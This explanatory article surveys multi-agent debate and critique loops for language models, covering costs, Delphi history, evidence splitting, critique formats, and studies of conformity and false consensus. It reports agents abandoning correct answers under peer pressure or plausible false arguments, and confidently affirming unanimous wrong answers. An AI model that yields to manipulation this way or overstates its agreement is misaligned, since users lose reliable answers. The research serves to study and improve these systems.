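# Critique-and-synthesis loops for language-model agents: when they converge, when they stall, and why disagreements should be recorded

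## What a critique-and-synthesis loop is

In a critique-and-synthesis loop, several language-model agents answer the same question separately, criticise one another's answers, and then revise or merge them into one result. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that reads text and writes more of it. An agent here is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and its own view of the discussion. The agents can all use the same model or different ones. Researchers have tried these loops on school mathematics, translation, biographies and risk estimates. They hope that one agent will catch another's mistakes, and that an answer that survives criticism deserves more trust than a first attempt.

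Research papers usually call the procedure multi-agent debate when the agents read each other's answers and revise their own. Designs differ in who writes the final text. With one shared draft, the steps are these:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing any other answer.
2. Each agent reads the answers, or the current draft once there is one, and writes a critique, meaning an objection to a specific answer or passage.
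3. One agent reads the answers and critiques and writes a synthesis: a single text or decision that takes account of them.
4. A stopping rule decides whether to end. If it says no, the loop returns to step 2.
5. The system delivers the last draft, together with a record of the objections that nobody resolved.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one round, though published systems merge or drop some of them. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, combine criticism and revision in a single call, using a prompt that includes the other agents' answers and asks for an updated one. The agents tend to end up with the same answer, but there is no separate synthesiser and no record of disputes at the end.

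### What a loop costs

With N agents and R rounds, the loop takes N + R(N + 1) model calls. Each agent makes one call to produce a proposal, and each round then takes N critiques and one synthesis. Three agents and two rounds therefore take 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 calls. A stopping rule adds one call per round if it asks a model whether to stop, and none if it only counts rounds.

The number of calls understates how much computation the loop uses, because the agents have more to read at every step. Suppose that all answers, critiques and drafts are equally long and that each agent reads everything from the earlier steps. In round one, three critics read three answers each, and the synthesiser reads those answers plus three critiques, which makes 15 texts. Round two starts with seven texts, so the critics read a total of 21 and the synthesiser reads 10. After two rounds, the agents have written 11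 texts and read 46, counting repeats. A third round would add another 47 readings, more than the first two together. Although the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

Designers can hold the reading down by passing on only the latest answers. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, do this with a small model on mathematics problems: three "generator" agents answer, then three "critic" agents read those answers and write new ones. That is six calls, and the agents still generate 33,818 tokens (word fragments) per question, about ten times as many as a single pass. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 36.7% with no exchange, 41.9% after one exchange and 43.3% after two. (The paper numbers the first answers as round one, so its "two rounds" contain one exchange. Round counts in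 this literature need checking before anyone compares them.)

Summaries are the other remedy. Du and colleagues ran into the limit on how much text their model could take in, so for five or more agents they had a model summarize the other agents' answers before passing them on, and performance improved. They also saw that in long debates the agents focused mostly on the latest contributions, so an early objection could drop out of the discussion even though it was still in their input. Newer models can take in far more text, which eases the limit, but reading that text still takes computation.

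### Voting, self-revision and judged debate

In a majority vote, several agents answer independently and a program picks the most common answer. Voting takes little compute, but unlike a loop, it cannot return an answer that no agent proposed. Du and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT and Google's Bard work out how long an interrupted download takes. ChatGPT first says 120 minutes and Bard says 100. After reading Bard's working, ChatGPT gives the right answer, 160. A vote between 120 and 100 could not have produced 160, though a second attempt without Bard's help might have. Voting also needs answers that a program can match against each other, so the same researchers left it out of their test on written biographies.

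The loop gains this flexibility by letting agents read each other's answers, so the answers are no longer separate. When three agents agree in a vote, each has reached the answer on its own, although copies of one model may well share a mistake. After a round of reading, their agreement may rest on one agent's argument that the other two adopted. Whether the exchange does better than a vote on the same budget is a separate question, which Pulici and colleagues, for instance, did not measure.

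Self-revision uses only one agent. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, gives itself feedback, rewrites the draft using that feedback, and repeats this up to four times. The results depended heavily on the task. With GPT-4, preference scores for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while accuracy on mathematics went from 92.9% to 93.1%. *Self-Refine* attributes the flat mathematics result to the feedback step, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics exceeded five points, so the model could fix errors that it did not reliably notice on its own.

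*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) calls this failure "degeneration of thought". Once a model has settled on an answer, further reflection produces nothing new, even if the answer is wrong. In one puzzle from the paper, a small circle rolls once around a circle three times its radius, and the model must say how many times the small circle turns. The correct answer is four, though three is tempting. A model reviewing its own work confirmed that its formula was right and stayed at three, while two agents debating each other reached four. On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right unaided, 27.5% with self-revision and 37.0% with debate.

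Such a gain could come from the other agent's contribution or just from the extra turns. Separating the two requires a reflection control, a comparison run in which agents get the same number of turns but never see their peers' answers. An ordinary self-revision baseline only approximates this control because it usually involves one agent, while the loop has several.

Judged debate is easy to confuse with the loop because the two share a name. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a human judge picks the winner. The method depends on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

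An example from Irving and colleagues shows how far debate is from a critique-and-synthesis loop. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice may object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob may reply that an expedited service takes only two weeks. But if Alice decides that Hawaii would be better and says so, she loses. Irving and colleagues grant that this rule would be unnatural between people who are learning from each other. The designer of a critique-and-synthesis loop hopes that agents will change their answers as Alice did. Two agents that win by opposing each other will keep doing so, which means their disagreement alone is little evidence about the question. An objection that survives in a loop may reflect a real problem, because every agent was free to give way.

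In practice, some systems fall between the two. Liang and colleagues tell one debater to disagree with the other, and a judge, also a language model, checks after each exchange whether the debate has produced a solution. If the debate reaches its limit of exchanges without one, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. As in a loop, the agents revise and the system delivers one answer, but some of the disagreement comes from the instruction to disagree.

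### From Delphi to the LLM Council

The basic design is seventy years older than language models. In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation began consulting experts through repeated questionnaires with feedback between rounds, a procedure that became known as the Delphi method. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that its aim was to obtain the most reliable consensus a group of experts could reach. In that first experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. Over five questionnaires, the ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest fell from about 100 to about three.

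Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, describes a version close to a modern loop. Her example question is the population of the world in the year 2000. Panel members first give an estimate. They then see the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, reconsider, and state their reasons. In the third questionnaire, they say which of the group's reasons they find unconvincing, and why. The fourth summarises the counter-arguments and the majority and minority opinions. Members then give a final figure, and the median of these becomes the group's answer. Members never learn who gave which answer or reason. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, says this anonymity protects against dominant individuals and pressure to conform.

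RAND also tested whether convergence made estimates more accurate. In 1964 one group of staff answered almanac questions over four rounds with feedback, while a control group answered twice without it. The group with feedback reached a sharper consensus, but at the second round its estimates were no more accurate than the control group's. Brown reports that the control group also converged, merely by thinking again, which makes it in effect a reflection control. Larger experiments in 1968, with about 13,000 answers from students, were more favorable to the method. Anonymous feedback improved the group's accuracy more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it worse. Dalkey nonetheless warned that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, and that a bad procedure may pool the misinformation instead of the knowledge. *Experiments in Group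 Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that most of the narrowing came between the first and second rounds.

The language-model versions appeared in 2023, Self-Refine in March and the two debate papers in May. Du and colleagues took inspiration from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* and do not cite the RAND work, although their method repeats much of it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) makes the connection explicit. Its language-model agents play both the expert panel and the mediator, who reports areas of agreement and disagreement back to the panel without names.

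Programmers met the idea mainly through LLM Council, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his description of it as a simple web application. Four models from different companies first answer the user's question in parallel. Each model then reviews and ranks the answers, which carry anonymous labels such as "Response A". Finally, a "chairman" model reads the answers and rankings and writes the final response. The program makes nine model calls in a single round and doesn't test whether to run another. According to the documentation of Nous, a programming framework whose developers analysed a copy of the code, the chairman's prompt, unlike the reviewers', attaches each model's name to its answer. The program also keeps every answer and ranking and shows them to the user, who can see where the models differed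 but not which differences mattered.

Karpathy tried the council on chapters of a book. VentureBeat reports that the models consistently ranked GPT-5.1's answers highest, while he found them too wordy and preferred Gemini's. This is one person's taste on one book, but it shows that reviewers can agree with each other and still disagree with the person they are working for.

### Arguments inside a single model

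Some of this back-and-forth now happens inside a single model. Developers train reasoning models, by rewarding correct answers, to write out a long line of thought before replying. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on 8,262 problems, using another model to label conversational behaviors in the written reasoning, or traces. After adjusting for length, the share of traces in which the model posed and answered its own questions was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and the share in which it reconciled conflicting views was 19 points higher. Such behaviors also became more common in separate training runs that rewarded only accuracy and correct formatting.

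There is some evidence that the habits help models reason. Amplifying an internal feature associated with conversational expressions of surprise raised a smaller model's accuracy on an arithmetic task from 27.1% to 54.8%, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"*, a news account of the study. This supports the idea that disagreement is useful in reasoning. It also means that the gains from loops with several agents measured in 2023, on models that did little of this unprompted, may shrink with models that already argue with themselves. An internal argument still lacks the loop's first step, producing answers separately, because each new "voice" continues a text that contains everything the earlier ones said.

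Agents that first answer separately can still agree on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues found that their debates typically ended with all the agents giving the same answer, which was sometimes wrong, and that the agents still affirmed it confidently. A designer therefore has to decide when to stop the loop and what to infer from agreement at that point.

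## Independent proposals and the criticism of them

A designer can infer more from agreement the more independently the agents formed their answers. The loop therefore begins with blind answers, so that each agent takes a position before it can copy another's. If an agent changes its answer in round one, an auditor can also compare the new answer with the blind one and look for the argument that justified the change.

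Averaging numerical forecasts reduces error less when the agents' errors are correlated. Suppose three agents make unbiased forecasts, each with error variance v (the average squared error), and a program averages them. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average has error variance v/3. If the errors of any two agents have correlation c, the variance is v(1 + 2c)/3, which equals v when c is 1, so two of the three agents add nothing. Blind answers prevent copying from causing correlation, but agents that are copies of one model reading the same documents can still make the same mistakes. To lower c further, a designer has to make the agents differ in their evidence, models or roles.

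### Different evidence

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, split the evidence on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Each question came with up to 30 documents that predated the outcome. Their system, InfoDelphi, ranks the documents by relevance and gives the top half to all three agents. It deals out the rest in turn, so each agent also has documents the others don't. The agents first forecast alone, then read one another's probabilities and written reasons and forecast again. A program combines the final forecasts, giving more weight to those further from 50%.

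The argument for splitting evidence treats each agent's error as a mixture. If ρ is the share of the evidence that is public, then:

error of agent j = ρ × (shared error) + (1 − ρ) × (private error of agent j)

If the private errors are unrelated to each other and to the shared error, and both kinds have the same variance, the correlation between two agents' errors is ρ²/(ρ² + (1 − ρ)²). This correlation is 1 when all the evidence is public and 0.5 when half of it is. By the earlier formula, averaging three agents in the second case removes a third of the error variance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that documents about the same question overlap in topic, so real private errors will be somewhat related.

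They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. InfoDelphi scored 0.178, against 0.202 for a debate in the style of Du and colleagues with shared evidence and 0.201 for one agent with a plain prompt. Changing one feature at a time gave these results:

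| Version of InfoDelphi | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.178 |
| Only 30% of the evidence shared | 0.191 |
| All evidence shared | 0.193 |
| A second exchange added | 0.196 |
| No exchange | 0.206 |
| Probabilities exchanged without reasons | 0.211 |

Agents that exchanged only probabilities did slightly worse than agents that exchanged nothing. A private document can help the other agents only if the agent holding it explains what it contains, so when a loop splits the evidence among agents and passes on only their conclusions, they don't benefit from each other's documents.

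These figures are too weak to support Li and colleagues' claim that diverse information is the key to useful deliberation. Over three runs with the same model, the full system averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so 0.178 was a better run than average. The 0.193 for fully shared evidence hardly differs from the full system's average. The case for exchanging reasons is stronger, because the gap is larger and the full system also beat its no-exchange version on two other models.

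### Different models

Copies of one model share its gaps in knowledge, so the obvious remedy is to mix models. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) modified four published debate systems so that each call went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 2.7% to 8.2% higher than the mean of the two single-model versions.

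That mean is a lenient baseline, since a designer could use the better model throughout. Compared with using only the better model, mixing models raised the score of Du and colleagues' method from 74.3% to 76.7%. It raised the ChatEval system's score only from 74.8% to 75.1%, and it lowered the AgentVerse system's from 75.7% to 74.0%. Most of the gains came from questions that one model could answer and the other could not. When both models failed on their own, the mixture seldom succeeded.

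If mixing models helps because they have different knowledge, a vote might give the same benefit without any discussion. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this with small open models. They had 80 teams of three different models debate for three rounds, and compared each debate with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same three models, the same number of answers as the debate produces. The debates averaged 88.4% accuracy and the votes 89.4%, a small but statistically reliable difference. Accuracy rose with the ability of a team's members but not with how different they were.

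Mixed teams were nonetheless better at correcting mistakes during the discussion, overturning 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Some of this advantage may come from a strong model persuading two weaker ones that had outvoted it. On this evidence, a designer who has already decided to run a discussion should mix model families, but this is not a reason to choose discussion over a vote. Both studies used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues did so deliberately, because a model that already gets nearly everything right leaves little for a debate to correct.

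### Different roles

Giving copies of one model different personas is cheaper than using several models. Ferreira and colleagues tried this too, with characters such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. For each model, they ranked trios of personas from nearly identical to as different as possible. Three near-identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on three benchmarks, compared with a debate without personas. The most varied trios recovered part of the loss. Designers vary personas to make the agents' first answers disagree more often, but the variety had no visible effect on how often they did. The personas came from a deliberately eccentric set, so sober professional roles may reduce accuracy less. Varying the randomness of each agent's output made no difference either.

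Roles that give agents different things to check have worked better. *Sci-Mind* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds mathematical models for competition problems. One agent, the Theorist, proposes a model and aims for mathematical coherence. Another, the Pragmatist, tests the proposal against the data supplied with the problem. On 111 problems with GPT-4o, automated graders gave the system 8.92 out of 10 for the rigour of its models, compared with 7.92 for a version whose debaters shared one aim and 7.68 for one in which a single model reflected on its own work. Human graders might see smaller differences, but the order is plausible. A Zen master and a "meticulous analyst" still answer the same question from the same material, whereas the Pragmatist uses data to answer a separate question, whether the proposed model fits.

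### Who reads what, and in what order

After the first answers, the designer has to settle which earlier contributions each agent may read. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, kept the models and prompts fixed and varied only this. Three small open models estimated how a world event would affect a measure of US inflation. With 20 events and five random seeds, each protocol ran 100 times, for two rounds each time. The protocols were:

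- Within-round: agents speak in turn, and each reads what the others have already written in the current round.
- Cross-round: agents read the previous round in full and nothing from the current one.
- Rank-adaptive: this works like cross-round, but a judge model scores the first-round answers. In round two, agents with higher scores tend to speak earlier, and the one with the lowest score does not speak.
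- No interaction: a reflection control, in which each agent simply answers twice.

| Protocol | Turns that name a peer and take a stance | Variety of wording (0 to 1) | Narrowing of the forecasts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-round | 32.0% | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| Cross-round | 28.2% | 0.640 | 0.359 |
| Rank-adaptive | 25.6% | 0.639 | 0.647 |
| No interaction | none possible | 0.717 | 0.325 |

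Zargari Marandi reads this as a trade-off between interaction and convergence. Agents engaged with each other most under the within-round protocol, and their forecasts converged most under the rank-adaptive protocol. The differences between these two protocols on both measures are statistically significant. The within-round and cross-round protocols did not differ significantly on any of the three measures, and neither narrowed the forecasts significantly more than no interaction did. Much of the apparent convergence in these runs therefore also occurs when agents answer twice without interacting.

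Agents under the rank-adaptive protocol cannot read the current round, so a new speaking order in round two, the last round, should not have changed what any of them wrote. That leaves the silencing as the explanation for the result. Removing the agent with the lowest score may narrow the range of forecasts because there are fewer of them, especially if the judge tends to give outliers low scores. The study did not compare the forecasts with actual inflation, and for some events, such as the Zika emergency of 2016, its notes record no confirmed link to prices. The protocol might suit a designer who needs agreement, but it is a poor choice for a loop meant to expose disputes, because the silenced agent may be the one that was right.

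The within-round protocol has a drawback that the table doesn't show. In round one, only the first speaker answers without seeing another agent's answer, so an early mistake can reach both of the other agents before they commit to their own. Shuffling the order, as Zargari Marandi did, stops one model from always going first, but later answers still depend on earlier ones. Having all agents give their first answers independently, and allowing replies within the round only afterwards, would avoid the problem.

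Anonymity is a separate choice. The agents in this experiment had neutral names such as Agent A throughout, so the experiment did not test whether agents defer to a famous model's name. Hiding names, as Delphi and LLM Council's review stage do, may not make agents fully anonymous, because a label that stays the same lets peers see which agent has backed down before. Changing the labels every round would prevent this, but it would also make it harder for a critic to check whether the agent it criticised had replied.

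### What a usable critique contains

Agents that see each other's answers do not always criticize them usefully. Zhang and colleagues noticed that agents responded mainly to whether their final answers matched and paid little attention to the reasoning. In one transcript, the question is what someone feels when having fun. Two agents first answer "pleasure" and one answers "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switch, so the majority answer becomes "laughter" even though no agent found an error.

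*Sci-Mind* requires more of its critic. Every critique must name the criterion that the proposal violates, cite the conflicting evidence in the data and suggest a direction for repair. One of the system's problems was to predict how an invasive species would spread across 48 counties. Similar past cases pointed to an equation for diffusion through continuous space. The dataset had population counts for each county and a list of which counties border each other, but no coordinates or distances. In the required format, the objection would run roughly as follows:

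- Criterion violated: the data must be able to support the model.
- Conflicting evidence: the equation needs a fine spatial grid, and the dataset records only which counties are neighbours.
- Suggested repair: model each county's population in steps, with spread along shared borders.

The Theorist reformulated the model in this way, and the resulting program ran. A critique in this form is also easy to audit, since anyone can open the dataset and look for coordinates. A vaguer critique, such as "The spatial assumptions seem questionable," would have been just as correct but much less useful. Jia and colleagues did not test the system without the format, so nobody knows how much the format contributed to its score.

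### Quotas and false criticism

A critic can also fail by finding nothing wrong, as ChatGPT usually did with its own mathematics in *Self-Refine*. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, prevent this by requiring the critic, prompted as a "pedantic quality auditor", to list exactly three potential inaccuracies, vague statements or missed requirements. The model then rewrites its draft. In all 10 trials, a judge preferred the rewritten draft to the original. But the same model wrote, criticised and judged the drafts, and every trial used the same project-planning task.

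A quota of three flaws produces objections whatever the state of the draft, as does the instruction to disagree in Liang and colleagues' debates. The critic must invent or inflate two flaws if the draft has only one, and must leave out seven if it has ten. Freeman and colleagues concede that the model may list three matters of style to satisfy the request. Their next prompt makes this worse, because it tells the model to correct every flaw in the critique and gives it no way to reject one. A safer version would let the critic report fewer than three flaws if it says what it checked, and let the writer decline an objection if it gives a reason.

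False objections become a larger problem as a draft improves, even without a quota. Suppose a critic flags 90% of wrong statements and 10% of correct ones. In a draft of 100 statements with 20 errors, it raises 18 valid objections and 8 false ones. Once revision has cut the errors to two, the same critic raises about two valid objections and ten false ones. A writer who accepts every objection will then mostly be changing correct statements.

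To judge a critic, a designer needs to know both the share of real errors it finds and the share of correct statements it attacks. A test could mix drafts containing planted errors with clean ones. Neither *Sci-Mind* nor Freeman and colleagues report such figures. Studies of debate offer an indirect measure by counting the wrong answers that discussion corrects and the right answers it makes wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that, compared with a single agent's direct answers, ChatEval, AgentVerse and Liang and colleagues' method corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong, while Du and colleagues' method did less of both. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates between small models, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. These counts combine the critic's mistakes with the writer's, since a false objection does no damage if the writer rejects it.

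A fixed procedure can make false objections easier to reject. *AutoMETA* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) uses a panel of agents to repeat published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies into one estimate. Each agent reads one study and extracts its figures, giving a page reference for every number and leaving doubtful entries blank with a note. The agents then criticise each other's entries, and each agent checks the objections against its source before revising. Software enforces rules about units, diagnostic thresholds and zero counts, and an ordinary statistical program pools the figures.

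On eight cardiology meta-analyses covering 114 studies, the panel's median error relative to the published estimates was 6.4%. A single agent that worked through all the studies without review had a median error of 34.0%, though part of that gap may come from dividing up the reading. Versions of the panel without the criticism or the enforced rules had errors of 12.4%, 25.1% and 28.1%, all at least roughly double the full panel's. Eight meta-analyses are a small sample, and the task is unusually well suited to criticism because a page reference settles most disputes about a number, while few objections to an argument or a forecast are so easy to settle.

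### A fact-checker with sources and a critic without them

Two reviewers who read the same material can make the same mistake. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that tries to prevent this by limiting what each reviewer can see. The Composer drafts a text from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with those sources and sends it back if it finds an unsupported claim. A draft that passes goes to the Critic, which judges its argument and clarity but cannot open the sources. The Critic's software has no function for retrieving them, so the restriction does not depend on the Critic following an instruction.

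The reasoning resembles the case for blind peer review. A reviewer who has read the evidence may fill a gap in the draft's argument without noticing, while one who hasn't must rely on the text alone, as an ordinary reader would. But a reviewer without the evidence could easily accept a well-written fabrication, so the Corroborator goes first. The Critic also judges each draft afresh, while the Composer keeps all the feedback from earlier attempts.

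In one case the system had to write a literature review from only a search transcript with titles, authors and snippets. The Composer invented themes in its first draft, and the Corroborator rejected it. In the second, the Composer pointed out the mismatch between the task and the source but delivered nothing. The third was a bare bibliography, which passed the fact-check but got a low score from the Critic because the task called for a synthesis. In the fourth, the Composer declined to fabricate a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and both reviewers accepted that. If the Corroborator had been the only reviewer, the bibliography would have been accepted. Waites notes that the system had access to theory about this kind of design, which may have shaped how it refused.

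The Corroborator judged 52% of 733 documents to be "fabricated", meaning that at least one claim lacked support in the sources. Waites takes the nearly even split between acceptance and rejection as a sign of genuine quality control, but random verdicts would produce the same split. He did not systematically compare the verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. A document judged "fabricated" could also be accurate. The Corroborator rejected six consecutive drafts about the system's own features, and Waites defends the rejections even where the features existed, because the documentation did not cover them. A reader of the record who took "fabricated" to mean false would conclude that the system lacked features it had.

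Even with separate information, both reviewers could share a weakness, because every agent in the system ran on a model from the Claude 4.5 family. Waites did not test a version in which the Critic could read the sources. He lists that kind of controlled comparison as the next step, and without it nobody can tell how much withholding the sources contributes beyond having two reviewers.

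## Why agents change their answers, and when agreement is false

After reading its peers' answers and critiques, an agent may change its own answer for any of three reasons. It may answer differently just because it was prompted a second time, adopt its peers' position simply because they hold it, or find their reasons convincing. A designer wants the third, but in all three cases the transcript shows a new answer with an explanation. If the agents then agree, their agreement may be false consensus, meaning that it comes from copying, deference or a shared error rather than independent grounds. The answer may still be right, but the number of agents that agree is weak evidence that it is.

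### Asked again, shown a position, given reasons

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the three causes by running the same round in parallel versions. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers subjects from law to physics. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the second round has records for 1,040 of these, or 5,200 pairs of one agent and one question. For each pair, the agent answered again in three separate calls that all started from the same first answer:

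- Self-reflection: the agent sees nothing from its peers. This is a reflection control.
- Stance only: the agent sees its peers' answers without their reasons.
- Full reasoning: the agent sees both the answers and the reasons.

The researchers then sorted the pairs by the least it took to change the agent's answer. A pair counts under "peers' answers" only if the agent kept its answer in self-reflection, and under "peers' reasons" only if it kept its answer in the first two conditions.

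| What changed the agent's answer | Pairs | Share | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reading peers' reasons | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |
| Nothing | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |

Being asked again accounts for more changes than peers' answers and peers' reasons combined. Reasons account for the fewest, and slightly more of those changes were harmful than helpful, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The sorting undercounts reasons, because an agent that would have found the argument convincing is still counted in the second row if the bare answers were enough to change its answer.

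The first two rows are also hard to separate. GPT-4o can give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three identical first-round calls gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. Each condition in the main experiment used a single call, so some agents in the second row probably changed their answers by chance. Prompt wording also made a difference, with 8.8% of answers changing when the prompt asked agents to answer "again" and 16.7% when it asked them to "reconsider".

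Agents that followed their peers were swayed mostly by how many peers gave an answer. In 250 cases where an agent had started with a wrong answer, Hao and colleagues showed it four constructed peer answers without reasons. The agent ended up right in 5.6% of cases with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The largest increase came with the second correct peer, when wrong peer answers no longer outnumbered correct ones. Agents seldom had that many correct peers in the real debates. Of 1,811 agents that began wrong and held steady in self-reflection, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% faced a correct majority.

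Agents were also influenced by their peers' reasons, not just by how many peers held an answer. After adjusting for the number of peers who shared an agent's first answer, agents adopted an available correct answer 33.1% of the time and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 24.4% of the time. When they could also read reasons, the rates were 40.4% and 32.1%, so reasons made both kinds of switch more likely by about the same amount. The gap between the two rates stayed between eight and nine points, but it should have widened if agents were good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

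A test with deliberately bad arguments supports the same conclusion. It used cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to be misled. Each agent received a correct answer presented as its own, and one peer offered a wrong answer in one of several forms.

| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Wrong answer with generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
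| Wrong answer with a plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The figures show the share of agents that adopted the wrong answer. They are far higher than in an ordinary debate, and the selection of cases makes GPT-4o look especially weak. Comparing figures within each column is more informative. Padding made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek's model less likely, but a false argument written for the specific question worked best on all three models.

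In this experiment, the exchange did not improve the group's decisions more than self-reflection did. On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 42.2% of the time after self-reflection and 45.9% after full reasoning. Yet a majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, up from 76.22% for the first answers. Individual accuracy can rise without changing the vote when an agent joins a majority that is already correct. Compared with self-reflection, full reasoning corrected the majority answer on 107 questions but made it wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens.

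### What unanimity is worth after discussion

A single round doesn't show what happens when discussion continues. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of one model, then repeated the experiment with three small open models. Their 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and whether to comply with risky requests. The agents first answered alone, then debated for three rounds, reading one another's previous responses each time. For 600 questions, the debates ran for twelve rounds. Each debate had a matching reflection control.

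| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers fixed before the agent wrote anything, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Accuracy after three rounds of debate, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after three rounds, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
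| Initially disputed questions with unanimous answers after twelve rounds, debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| The same, reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

To get the first two rows, the researchers took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted everything the agent had written in that turn, and forced it to answer immediately. With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer matched the new answer in 65.4% of the changes made in debate. In most of these cases, the agent had settled on its answer by the time it finished reading, then wrote an argument for it. Under reflection, where an agent had only its own thinking to draw on, the answer more often changed during the writing.

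The agents may still have taken the arguments into account. Batra and colleagues also split the peers' messages into answers and reasoning and measured how far each part moved an agent that disagreed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied the odds of the peer's option, relative to the agent's own, by about 1.8, while the reasoning without its final line multiplied them by about 3.7. The model apparently takes in the argument as it reads, though the reasoning may also give the answer away, which would inflate its measured effect. An auditor who wants to know why an agent changed its mind will therefore often learn more from the message the agent had just read than from the explanation it wrote afterwards.

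The rise in unanimous wrong answers is the clearest sign of false consensus in these results. With Llama, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer for 11.8% of questions after reflection and 19.2% after debate. Debate mostly entrenched the initial majority's answer. Of the groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous, between 73% and 83% settled on that answer. With Qwen and Gemma, that share was about the same whether the majority was right or wrong. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups each ended unanimous on its answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection.

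#### Counting effective voters

Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of "effective independent voters". The formula follows from the earlier one for averaged forecasts and gives the number of fully independent agents that would do as well as three correlated ones:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between agents' errors on the same question. If the agents err independently, ρ is 0 and three agents count as three independent voters. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.5, and if they are always right or wrong together, they count as one. After twelve rounds on disputed questions, the debating groups counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, so ρ was at least 0.9. The groups that only reflected counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

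A value near one means only that agreement from a second and third agent adds almost no information to the first agent's answer. The value would also be one if discussion brought all three agents to the correct answer whenever one of them had found it, because they would still be right and wrong together. Accuracy measures whether the shared answer is better than before, and here it barely improved on the first vote. This fits a mathematical result, summarised in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), that debate among identical agents leaves their expected correctness unchanged.

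A unanimous verdict from such a debate deserves about as much trust as the first vote. A reader who sees only the final 3–0 vote cannot tell whether the agents started at 3–0 or 2–1, and a verdict that started at 3–0 deserves more trust. Agents this small may give in more easily than larger ones, and the twelve-round figures for wrong answers come from only about 45 groups per model, so the sizes of these effects may be different in stronger systems.

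### Agents that argue without moving

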